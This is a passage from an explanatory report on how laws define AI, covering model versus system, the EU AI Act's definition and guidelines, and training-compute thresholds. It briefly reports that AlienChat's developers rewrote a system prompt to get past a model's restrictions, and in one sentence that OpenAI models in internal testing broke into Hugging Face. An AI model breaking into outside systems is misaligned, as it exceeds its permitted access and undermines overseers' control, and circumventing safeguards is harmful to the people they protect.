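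Whether "narrow AI" is a full or a diminished kind of AI depends on how AI is defined, as the status of "delegative democracy" depends on how democracy is defined. If AI means general intelligence, or competence across roughly the range of tasks that people can do, a chess program has some of the competence but not the range, so it is AI only in a diminished sense. Under the OECD's definition of an AI system, a credit-scoring program is a full instance that happens to do one thing. Someone who says that real AI does not yet exist and someone who says that AI decides who gets a loan may therefore agree on every fact about the software and differ only on the definition.

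The choice of root also matters for safety. A drafter who thinks of narrow AI as only partly AI may leave it out of a rule on dangerous systems, yet the protein-design model is narrow and might help someone make a toxin. The diminished reading also requires a limit on how many tasks a system can master and still count as narrow, and nobody has set one. A statistician could also classify the credit score as a kind of regression instead of a kind of AI, just as Bagley moved Colombia from one noun to another.

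The term "general-purpose AI model" refers to a model rather than a system. The European AI Act uses it for models that competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but Sun and colleagues observe that the Act does not clearly define "model" itself. They also trace the origin of "general-purpose". A 2016 definition described machine-learning models as statistical approximations of limited scope. Models generally did one thing at the time, so there was no need for a term for those that did many. By 2021 researchers were writing of "foundation models", which developers train on huge amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks, and the European term came soon after.

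"Frontier" is an unusual label because it compares a model with other models. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was at the frontier then. Even with its parameters unchanged, it would have left the class because developers went on to train better models. The definition of "frontier model" can thus stay the same while the models that meet it change every few months. A study of frontier models in 2023 and a repetition of it in 2026 would test different models, and a reader who compared the results might mistake that difference for a trend.

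A safety rule that covers only frontier models can miss dangerous ones, because a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after ten better models have appeared. The small model in the sixth test case was never at the frontier, though it learned from one that was. Legislators could put a date in the term, such as "the most capable models of 2024", but they have mostly replaced the comparison with a fixed number. That keeps the class stable, but the number may not track what the models can do.

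New York's "automated decision system" is a subtype of decision-making procedure rather than of AI, alongside an official with a rulebook and a committee that votes. This only loosely fits Collier and Levitsky's strategy, because scholars of Brazil kept the word "democratic" and changed the noun, whereas New York's term also drops the word "AI". The effect is similar, though. One can say that the housing office uses an automated decision system but not an AI system without stretching either concept or having to settle what "infers" means. The term excludes the protein-design model and the frontier model by itself, which is right for a rule about fairness to applicants but wrong for a rule about weapons.

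### Model and system as part and whole

A model is part of an AI system, as a branch is part of a tree, and a recital to the AI Act confirms that a model on its own is not a system. Generative AI systems are a kind of AI system. The attributes of a general concept pass down to its kinds, so a duty that binds all AI systems binds generative ones too. Attributes do not pass from a whole to its parts in this way, so a statute has to specify whether a duty on systems also binds the developer of a model inside one.

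Sun and colleagues tried to determine where an AI model ends and the rest of the AI system begins. They searched three academic databases for English-language papers from 2012 onwards in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. The search returned 896 papers, and they kept 37 after screening. In these papers and the policy documents, which they searched by hand, they counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", although several laws and guidelines now place duties on model developers.

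The OECD's changing use of the word "model" resembles one of Sartori's examples. In its 2019 scoping paper, a model was a representation of the environment that a system could use in choosing what to do. Some systems have no such representation and instead learn by trial and error which action works best in which situation, a method engineers call model-free reinforcement learning. By 2024 the OECD had widened "model" to include any function that turns inputs into outputs. Under that definition, the learned rule for choosing actions is itself a model, so even a model-free system has one. Sartori allowed writers to drop an attribute if they did so openly, but the 2024 memorandum keeps the old sense alongside the new one, and a lawyer may pick either.

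Sun and colleagues adopt the newer sense because it is hard to say what a chatbot's model is a model of. Starting from the OECD's wording, they look for a test that a person without technical training could apply. They conclude that something belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. The architecture also counts, because the parameters can do nothing without it.

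| Component | What it does | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the parameters set in training | yes |
| Adapter | a small set of extra parameters, trained later and attached to the originals | yes |
| System prompt | standing instructions that the developer of a product places before the user's text | no |
| Retrieval database | documents that the system looks up while answering | no |
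| Temperature | a setting that makes the choice of words more or less random | no |
| Filter | blocks certain inputs or outputs | disputed if trained, otherwise no |

Under the two conditions, a filter trained to recognise abusive text would be part of the model, but elsewhere Sun and colleagues treat filters as components of the system outside the model. Under their rule for telling one model from two, trained parts form a single model only if they work together on one inference and are of no use for it separately. A trained filter can usually work by itself, so it is better to call it a second model in the same system.

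Companies' own labels do not reliably separate models from systems. OpenAI documented GPT-3 in a "model card" but has issued "system cards" since GPT-4. Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filters that belong to the product rather than the model. Sun and colleagues argue that the label should make no legal difference, and that a company selling a package containing a model should keep a model provider's duties.

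Sun and colleagues wrote the test for neural networks, the layered kind of model behind current language models, so it does not settle what counts as the model in the hand-written chess program. It also does not determine when a changed model becomes a new one. A short round of further training can remove a model's safeguards, and a long one may change its behaviour very little.

### The AlienChat case

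A Chinese criminal case shows why this boundary matters. *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026), a report in the Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报), describes AlienChat, a companion app that let people converse with invented characters. Its developers did not train a model but connected the app to a large language model from abroad, and they charged for membership. The app had more than 116,000 registered users, over 24,000 of whom paid, and it took in about 3.6 million yuan. Police examiners read 12,495 chat passages from 150 randomly selected paying users and judged 3,618 of the passages, about 29%, obscene. Those passages involved 141 of the 150 users.

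According to Sun and colleagues, the defendants argued that the model itself could write such text and that the app only gave access to that ability. In September 2025 a Shanghai district court nevertheless convicted two of them of producing obscene materials for profit, sentencing one to four years and the other to eighteen months. The court based much of its reasoning on the system prompt, which the developers had written and rewritten to get past the model's restrictions.

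On 3 December 2026 an appeal court kept both sentences but changed the offence to producing and disseminating. According to 刘 (2026), in the Beijing News report *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, the alleged offence had already changed twice for one defendant, from producing when police detained the defendant, to producing and disseminating when prosecutors approved the arrest, to disseminating alone in the indictment. "Disseminating" suits someone who passes on what a model has made, and "producing" suits someone who helped make it.

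Sun and colleagues say that their definitions lead to the same result the trial court reached, because the developers changed the system and not the model. That description is correct, but it explains little of the verdict. If the developers had trained an adapter on erotic chats, the same definitions would have placed the change inside the model, and the developers would hardly have been less responsible. Their responsibility depended on who made the change and why. The boundary between model and system helps identify who made it, since the model and the app came from different companies. The examiners' figures don't separate the model's contribution from the developers'. To do that, someone would have to run the same model without the rewritten prompts and count how many passages were still obscene.

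The boundary can also determine how far a remedy goes, because a rule or settlement that covers only one part of a system leaves the other parts free for new uses. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the web and sold a search engine for faces. In a settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, it agreed to keep most private companies out of its database of faceprints, the strings of numbers that represent faces. The settlement did not restrict the recognition algorithm, which Clearview could go on selling without the database. Regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia objected to both the database and the way the company had gathered its images.

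### Too many adjectives

One objection is that adding subtypes brings back the confusion they were supposed to cure. Collier and Levitsky found hundreds of terms, many of which meant approximately the same thing, and feared that research would become a "competition to see who can come up with the next famous concept". The problem may be worse in AI. A 2023 review by Matthijs Maas, cited by Sun and colleagues, found 101 definitions for 69 terms connected with advanced AI.

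Collier and Levitsky advise writers to state their root concept, use few terms and avoid coining unnecessary ones. The latest version of their essay adds that review articles can help by clarifying the main concepts. Their advice on new terms seems to conflict with that of Sun and colleagues, who tell legislators to coin a term when no technical one fits what they want to regulate. Sun and colleagues prefer a new term to stretching the word "model". For example, they say a law should include an explicit provision to cover a recommendation system that has no identifiable model.

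The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to, since both are aimed at words whose meaning readers have to guess. A new subtype is harmless if it picks out a set of cases that no existing term covers and someone has a reason to treat those cases differently. "Generative" and "general-purpose" both meet this condition, since the protein-design model is generative but does only one kind of task. "Automated decision system" also meets it, because none of the AI terms in the table clearly covers both the housing formula and the credit score. "Foundation model" and "general-purpose AI model" cover nearly the same models, so it is harder to see why people writing about AI policy need both, unless they say which models belong to one and not the other.

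## Definitions by technique or architecture, and the European AI Act

Lawmakers who want a checkable definition of AI often define it by technique. The European Union did this in the first draft of its AI Act. The final Act instead describes how an AI system works, but later European Commission guidelines partly brought techniques back. As a result, it is unclear whether an ordinary credit score is an AI system under European law.

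### The list of 2021

The Commission, which drafts European legislation, published its proposal in April 2021. Software had to pass two tests to count as an AI system. It had to be able to produce outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influenced its surroundings, for objectives that people had set. Its developers also had to have used at least one technique from an annex, which had three groups:

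- (a) machine learning;
- (b) logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that specialists have supplied;
- (c) statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (a way of revising probabilities as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods.

Most of the criticism concerned group (c). The computer scientist Patrick Glauner told German and French parliamentarians in May 2021 that the proposal would classify almost all software as AI. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (Glauner, 2022), a chapter based on that testimony, gives the example of a program that computes a mean, which is a statistical procedure. The example omits the definition's other requirement, that the output serve as a prediction, recommendation or decision. That requirement hardly narrows the definition, because a shop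 that orders next week's milk according to its average past sales is using a mean as a prediction. Glauner also noted that the definition was too narrow in one respect, since the word "software" left out AI built directly into hardware.

*The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024), a history of the Act's drafting, divides respondents into two camps. One wanted a broad definition because automated decisions can harm people whatever the technique behind them, and some in this camp proposed calling the law a "Software Act". The other wanted a narrow definition, and companies and business associations, including IBM and Intel, complained that the proposal covered too much. They could point to estimates that compliance would cost about €5,000 to €400,000, although other researchers doubted those figures.

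The Legal Affairs Committee of the European Parliament went furthest, in a draft opinion of March 2022 that would have removed logic-based systems as well. Supporters argued that opaque and unpredictable behaviour comes from systems that learn, not from programs that follow written rules. Opponents replied that expert systems can be dangerous because they give good reasons for their advice, and users are more likely to follow wrong advice when it comes with a plausible reason.

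### From techniques to inference

The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, agreed on its own version in November 2022. It deleted the annex and named only machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches in the definition, so group (c) was no longer named. But its new recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of a European law that guide interpretation without creating duties, listed logistic regression, Bayesian estimation and search among the examples of the two remaining groups. The Council's version also introduced the word "infers", and Trincado Castán found no explanation for this in the recitals or the negotiating documents.

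In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a definition that named no techniques. It covered machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. It did not list "content" among these outputs, but a recital explained that content counted as a kind of prediction.

The OECD revised its definition that November, adding several terms that had already appeared in the Union's own drafts: "infers" in the Council's text, "content" in the Commission's, and "explicit or implicit objectives" in the Parliament's. A month later the European negotiators settled on wording that closely follows the OECD's, partly to match an international standard.

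That wording became Article 3(1) of the final Act. Recital 12 names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that make inference possible, so groups (a) and (b) remain in the explanatory text. Trincado Castán argues that they are only examples, since the recital uses "include" and a closed list would contradict the article. In its guidelines, however, the Commission calls these two groups "AI techniques" and discusses no others.

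### Seven elements and one filter

The definition in Article 3(1) has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission (2025) issued a first version of its guidelines on 6 February and a second on 29 July. Neither version is binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The second version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), divides the definition into seven elements.

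| Element | How the Commission reads it | Software that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | runs on hardware and software, including quantum and biological computers | none |
| Autonomy | can produce an output that no person controls by hand or specifies exactly | tools that people operate entirely by hand |
| Adaptiveness | may learn after deployment but need not | none |
| Objectives | may be explicit or implicit | none |
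| Inference | comes from machine learning or from logic- and knowledge-based methods | most ordinary programs |
| Outputs | predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | very little |
| Influence on surroundings | affects physical objects or digital spaces, including data flows | very little |

Sartori's point that an extra attribute may exclude nothing describes Article 3(1) well. Six of the seven attributes leave the set of computer programs almost unchanged, so

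AI systems ≈ E(infers),

where E(infers) is the set of programs that infer. The definition looks demanding because it is long, but nearly all the sorting depends on one word. The Commission more or less accepts this, calling the ability to infer a "key, indispensable condition". It also calls autonomy a necessary condition, but a system that needs a person to type in every input can still meet it. The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, objects that most programs run by themselves once someone has written them, and mentions the word processor in which it wrote the article.

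Recital 12 uses "infer" both for obtaining an output from an input and for deriving a model or an algorithm from data. A pocket calculator infers in the first sense, so that sense excludes nothing. Inference in the second sense happens mainly while developers are building the system, and the Commission says that the phrase "infers how to" refers to this building phase. On that reading, a language model infers because training set its parameters, even if nobody has changed them since.

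This works for machine learning but much less well for expert systems, because programmers build those by writing down specialists' knowledge as rules, not by deriving them from data. Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". That seems to describe an expert system exactly, yet the Commission includes expert systems because they reason from the knowledge they contain. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) concludes that the Act does not cover traditional rule-based programs, even complex ones in high-risk uses, with a possible exception for expert systems that draw elaborate inferences from an extensive knowledge base.

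It is unclear how elaborate the inferences must be. Linklaters remarks that every computer program uses logic. The Commission cites early medical diagnosis systems as a prominent example of knowledge-based AI, but later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without saying how the two differ.

### What the guidelines exclude

The Commission then describes four kinds of system that fall, or may fall, outside the definition, although some of them can infer "in a narrow manner".

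The first category is systems for improving mathematical optimisation, such as machine learning that speeds up a physical simulation of the atmosphere or a program that predicts traffic in order to allocate a satellite's bandwidth. The second is basic data processing, such as sorting a customer database, using an ordinary spreadsheet or drawing a sales chart. The third is systems that use classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for problems too large to solve exactly. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses minimax, a method that looks several moves ahead, assumes the opponent will always choose the best reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The fourth category is simple prediction systems, such as one that uses last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast.

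The exclusions have no common principle, though each sounds reasonable alone. The Commission excludes the chess program because it does not learn from data, but includes expert systems, which do not learn from data either. It also lists "search and optimisation methods" among its logic- and knowledge-based AI techniques, and minimax is a search method. Linklaters finds the weather example hard to understand, because the Commission seems to exclude the system for its purpose and not its technology. Margaret Mitchell thought that nearly the same words in the OECD's definition covered an ordinary weather forecast.

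The Commission also excludes every system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if it technically uses machine learning. Suppose 5 in every 100 borrowers default. A rule that predicts nobody will default is right 95% of the time. A lender's neural network that turns down some reliable borrowers and accepts some unreliable ones may also be right 95% of the time, so on a literal reading the Act would not cover it, because it is no more accurate than the simple rule. The Commission probably did not intend this, since its examples are all trivial predictors that nobody would mistake for AI. But the exclusion covers "all" such systems, and a lender could cite it to argue that its network is exempt.

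The Commission also treats many years of established use as one sign that a system does only basic data processing. Linklaters calls this unprincipled and compares it to the old idea that AI is whatever computers cannot yet do. Neural networks are also old by that standard, since Trincado Castán dates the first attempt at one to 1958 and the standard method of training layered networks to 1986. Using age as a criterion also means that a system can stop counting as AI without any change to the system or to the people it affects.

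### The credit score

Logistic regression, the method behind the credit score in the second test case, fell under the 2021 annex as a statistical approach, and a recital in the Council's version listed it as an example. The final Act does not name it. Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the news service MLex, wrote on 5 February 2025 that a dispute over the method between Commission departments had delayed the guidelines. Bertuzzi reported the next day that the published guidelines excluded logistic regression, as the financial sector, especially banks, had requested.

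The text does not clearly exclude logistic regression. It excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". This can mean that anything using logistic regression is excluded, or that regression is an example of an optimisation method and the exclusion covers programs that make such methods run faster. The legal blog Data Protection Report, in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), treats the exclusion of logistic regression as explicit.

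The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, argues instead that the Act covers logistic regression when it is used to make decisions about people, and excludes it only when it is used to speed up calculations. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) relies on the Commission's own distinction between adjustments that improve a system's computational performance, which leave it outside the Act, and adjustments to its decision-making model. Fitting a regression to past cases to decide who receives public benefits is an adjustment of the second kind.

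The ICCL also finds that the Commission contradicts Recital 12. The recital says that inference goes beyond basic data processing because it enables "learning, reasoning or modelling", and any one of the three should be enough. The Commission accepts that the excluded models can infer but denies that they go beyond basic data processing.

The ICCL has the better legal argument, since a non-binding guideline cannot remove what the Act includes, and a method that fits weights to past loans plainly learns from data. But if Bertuzzi is right about the lobbying, the Commission may still have meant to exclude such methods. The July version kept the passages that the ICCL criticised. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, repeat that not every automated decision-making system is AI and refer readers to the 2025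 guidelines for details.

Mathematics does not help the Commission either. To fit a logistic regression, a computer looks for the weights that make the following sum over past borrowers as small as possible:

L = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the probability of default that the formula gives a borrower, and y is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise. A borrower who defaulted adds 0.11 to the sum if the formula gave a 90% chance of default, and 2.30 if it gave 10%, so confident mistakes add the most. No equation gives the best weights directly, so the computer improves them in small steps.

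Developers train a neural network that predicts default by minimising the same sum in much the same way. The only difference is that p comes from many layers of weighted sums instead of one, and logistic regression is itself a neural network with a single unit. Fitting a logistic regression is an optimisation problem, and so is training a frontier language model. Linklaters points out that many AI tools simply solve optimisation problems. *How many neurons must a system compute* (2025), on the blog Technology's Legal Edge, likewise finds no inherent difference between the basic operations underlying the techniques that the Commission separates.

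This does not prove that a law should treat the two alike. A credit score is much easier to inspect than a large network, which would be a good reason for a lighter duty to explain decisions, but not for dropping the duty to look for bias, because both models learn from the same past loans and can reproduce the same past discrimination. A lender could also avoid the Act by changing its scoring model back to a regression. Trincado Castán had hoped that a definition without a list of techniques would prevent this.

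### Scoring the definitions

Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024), in *How VADER is your AI?*, tried to make such arguments more systematic. VADER stands for "validated as appropriately-defined for regulation", and it consists of seven requirements, which they call premises:

1. The definition names no technology that may become obsolete.
2. It does not favour or burden particular sectors of the market.
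3. Its technical terms are unambiguous.
4. It uses only objective terms.
5. It excludes works from fields outside computing.
6. It excludes computing techniques and systems that are not AI.
7. It includes every AI technique.

A definition that fails requirement 2, 5 or 6 gets the worst score, "critical risk", meaning a risk of regulating things that are not AI. One that fails only some of the others gets "revision needed", and one that fails none is "appropriate for regulation". The method does not weight the requirements or calculate a total score. To judge the last three requirements, Bezerra and colleagues drew up a set of examples from textbooks, curricula and official classifications, sorted into AI techniques, computing that is not AI, and works from other fields. They compared the wording of each definition with these examples.

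Their seven definitions were the OECD's of 2019 and 2023, President Biden's executive order, the American Algorithmic Accountability bill of 2023, the European Commission's proposal of 2021, a British bill and a Brazilian one. They rated none of them appropriate for regulation. They rated the OECD's 2023 version a critical risk because a thermostat, or a steam engine's speed governor, can be said to make decisions that influence a physical environment. They rated Brazil's bill higher, as "revision needed". It named machine learning and logic-based methods, which kept out other software, but it left out search methods and generative AI.

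Bezerra and colleagues rate the 2021 proposal for the European AI Act inconsistently. Their discussion scores it as a critical risk because "statistical approaches" and "search and optimization methods" cover work that is not AI, but their summary table gives it "revision needed". Their conclusion counts five definitions in the worst category, which matches the table. Under their own rules, the critical-risk score is correct, because the proposal fails requirements 5 and 6. The final Act was not among the seven definitions they assessed. Its wording is so close to the OECD's 2023 version that the article alone would presumably earn the same score, although recital 12 might keep the definition from covering steam engines.

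VADER is a useful checklist, but its scores are of limited use to a legislator for two reasons. First, its examples already divide techniques into AI and not AI, so a definition scores well if it agrees with the people who made the division. They count statistical work as AI only if it uses algorithmic models and assumes nothing about the process that produced the data, so a bank's logistic regression could fall on either side, depending on what the analyst assumed. Second, none of the requirements mentions harm. A definition could match the field of AI perfectly and still be useless for the purpose of a particular law. Schuett's tests for over- and under-inclusiveness check whether a definition suits that purpose.

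Bezerra and colleagues also recommend that a definition include a list of techniques that only AI systems use. The European Union had just abandoned such a list, and keeping one up to date would be hard to reconcile with their first requirement.

### Future-proof and harmless

Defenders of the Act's broad wording reply that a definition without a list of techniques will still work when the techniques change, and that covering too much software does no harm because the burdensome duties apply to much narrower classes of systems.

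Trincado Castán argues that a law that names techniques adapts poorly to change, because it gives developers a reason to use other techniques and doesn't cover methods that nobody has invented yet. Other European laws can also reuse a general definition, as the Commission's proposal on liability for AI did. The events of those years support the argument about change less than they seem to. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months after the 2021 proposal, but the proposal's definition would have covered it, since language models are a product of machine learning and "content" was already among the outputs.

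The proposal's broad list of techniques covered general-purpose models, the only serious challenge to it so far, but its sorting of systems by intended purpose could not handle them. Lawmakers had to add separate rules for these models, the strictest of which apply by presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The functional definition needed guidelines within days of taking effect, and those guidelines still considered how long a technique had been in use.

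The argument that the Act's broad definition is harmless rests on how few systems the Act regulates. The Commission writes in its guidelines that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. Linklaters criticises nearly every part of the definition but concludes that its flaws may not matter in practice, because the Act is "inch wide; mile deep". The firm argues that anything sophisticated enough to be used in the strictly regulated areas will usually clearly be AI.

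Some duties, however, depend only on the broad definition. Article 4 requires every provider and deployer of an AI system to attend to the AI literacy of their staff. This covers roughly everyone who supplies such a system or uses one professionally, including a bakery that answers its e-mail with a chatbot. The bans in Article 5 can also apply to any AI system, whatever its class, if someone uses it for a forbidden purpose. Article 50 adds transparency duties, but only for certain kinds of system, such as those that generate images or text.

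*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, changed several of these rules but not the definition of AI in Article 3(1). Elsewhere in Article 3, it rewrote the definition of "safety component" and defined small and medium-sized companies. Article 4 still applies to every AI system, but in a weaker form. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. Now they must take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The legislators had concluded that the old duty burdened small companies in particular. The defenders are therefore now close to right about the cost of over-inclusion, since the bakery can probably comply with a short training session.

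The bans grew from eight to ten. The new ones cover systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. They began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, adds that the existing bans remain in force and that the transparency duties have generally applied since August 2026. The high-risk duties, which were supposed to be the most substantial part of the Act, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. For now, a company whose system is not a general-purpose model mostly faces the literacy duty, the bans and the transparency rules.

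The definition also determines who receives a permission under the new Article 4a, which allows providers and deployers of AI systems, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias. If a bank's logistic regression is not an AI system, the bank may have no right under this article to use such data to check whether its score treats ethnic groups differently, while a competitor with a neural network has that right.

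The defence also covers only systems that the definition wrongly includes. A wrong exclusion is much more serious, because it also rules out high-risk status. Linklaters assumes that the uses the Act regulates most heavily will need sophisticated technology, but lending and public benefits are both on the high-risk list, and people have long used simple formulas for both. The bans have the same gap. Article 5 forbids certain kinds of social scoring by AI systems. If a city cut residents' services according to points for bad behaviour, with weights that officials had chosen, the ban would probably not apply, since people alone wrote the rules, though other laws might stop the city.

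### Neural networks and trained parameters

If "infers" is too vague and the annex was too broad, a lawmaker could try a narrower technical test. It could cover systems that contain a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units that each add up weighted inputs and pass the result through a fixed function. Or it could cover anything with trained parameters, however few. Linklaters similarly suggested presuming that, for now, only certain technologies, such as machine learning, count as AI.

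The main advantage of definitions by technique is that people can check them. A developer knows whether a system contains a neural network, and an inspector with access to the files can find out. Two researchers sorting the same hundred products by technique would rarely disagree, and readers would know what the "AI" group in their study contained. The term "infers" in the European AI Act's definition is harder to check and to apply consistently.

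But neither test is a good measure of risk. The neural-network test puts a network that reads handwritten postcodes in the same class as the one behind a frontier language model. It excludes a lender's decision trees, which sort applicants by a long series of learned yes-or-no questions and may be just as opaque. The test of trained parameters includes the trees, but it also includes a straight line that a student fits to ten measurements. Even a trivial change can affect the result. If the housing office let a computer adjust one weight in its formula to fit past cases, a law based on this test would start to cover the formula.

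Narrow tests also become outdated. In the 1970s and 1980s the leading AI programs were expert systems such as MYCIN, which used rules supplied by doctors to diagnose blood infections about as accurately as doctors did. A legislator who wanted a precise technical test in 1985 would sensibly have written "knowledge-based system". That law would still be clear, but it would now cover almost none of the programs that people worry about. A test that names neural networks could also become outdated, though nobody can say when. A test based on "trained parameters" would probably last longer, because it does not depend on how the parameters are arranged.

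The table applies three definitions to the seven test cases. It assumes that the protein-design model is a neural network and that the models come with an interface, so they count as systems.

| Test case | Commission's 2021 list | Final Act with the 2025 guidelines | Contains a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing formula | debatable | no | no |
| Credit score | yes | disputed | no, unless a single unit counts |
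| Chess program | yes | no, by the guidelines' own example | no |
| Protein-design model | yes | yes | yes |
| Frontier language model | yes | yes | yes |
| Small model trained on its outputs | yes | yes | yes |
| Hiring product | yes | yes | yes |

It is debatable whether the 2021 list covers the housing formula. "Statistical approach" hardly fits because nobody used data to choose the formula's weights, but "knowledge-based approach" might fit if the officials count as experts. The 2021 definition covered the chess program, which endangers nobody, because search was on the list. The final Act improves on this by excluding the chess program, but it also excludes the housing formula, which can cause a family to lose its home.

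The three definitions differ only in the top three rows, which cover programs that would run on an old laptop. They give the same result in the bottom four rows, and would do so for the postcode reader too. The five years of argument over techniques were therefore about where AI begins, which matters a good deal to banks and benefit claimants. None of these definitions can separate a protein-design model from a frontier language model, or either of them from a product that ranks job applicants.

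## Definitions by training compute

Training compute separates systems that a test for neural networks groups together. Fitting the credit score in the second test case takes about 10⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP), while training a frontier language model takes more than 10²⁵, ten million billion times as many. A lawmaker could set a threshold almost anywhere in that gap without deciding what "infers" means. But the thresholds now in force are near the top of the range, where models may differ only by a factor of two or three, so how developers count FLOP can determine whether a model is covered.

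### Counting the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two methods. One is the familiar rule of thumb, six operations per parameter for each word fragment. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters. Leading models train on around 15 trillion word fragments, according to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, an essay on AI law. That gives

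6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the training compute of published models, puts this one at 3.8 × 10²⁵.

In the other method, a developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds each ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached in practice. The Commission's example is a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at half their top speed, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three weeks.

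Deciding which computation to count is harder. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, says that there is no agreed standard and that most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. The Commission asks developers to add the computation for fine-tuning, further training after that stage, and for generating training data that is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count, and neither does the training of a larger model whose outputs the new model learned from.

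The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are within 30% of the true figure, so a developer who estimates 8 × 10²⁴ may have used slightly more than 10²⁵. This uncertainty is small compared with the disputes over whether logistic regression counts as AI.

### The thresholds in force

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's indicative criterion for general-purpose models | more than 10²³ FLOP, in a model that generates language, or images or video from text | technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
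| EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk | more than 10²⁵ FLOP, in a general-purpose model | notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ operations; further duties if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million | transparency and incident reports; for the larger developers, a published safety framework |
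| New York's RAISE Act as amended, from January 2027 | more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | a published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |

The Commission decided that it could not list the tasks that make a model general-purpose and used training compute as a simple indicator. It started from a recital about models with at least a billion parameters and looked at eight models of roughly that size, which had used between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The original working paper had proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission explains that it raised the figure to 10²³ because several of its earlier examples were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it did not think the Act should cover. Because it chose the threshold partly to get the set of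 models it wanted, the figure does not establish where generality begins.

Whether a model is general-purpose also depends on what it can do. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model below the compute threshold is general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks. The rules for systemic risk apply only to models already classified as general-purpose, which fits Sartori's advice to classify before measuring.

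The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". It presumes that a general-purpose model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed this threshold, which may be before training starts. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't count as evidence, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

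Caputo expects the compute threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because regulators cannot evaluate every general-purpose model to see which are dangerous. When the guidelines appeared, the technology news site The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be.

The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). By the end of August, it had asked more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for information on systemic risk.

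A legal commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), describes these requests and points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development that are not yet on the market. It is therefore debatable whether the Act's other duties apply before release, even though a developer may have to report a model before training it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

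California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers foundation models and counts later rounds of training towards a model's total training compute. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a $100 million threshold for training costs. The amended act replaced this with a threshold for the developer's revenue, as in California.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first government rule with a compute threshold. It required reports on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Caputo notes that the order also covered data centres able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

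### Why lawmakers count operations

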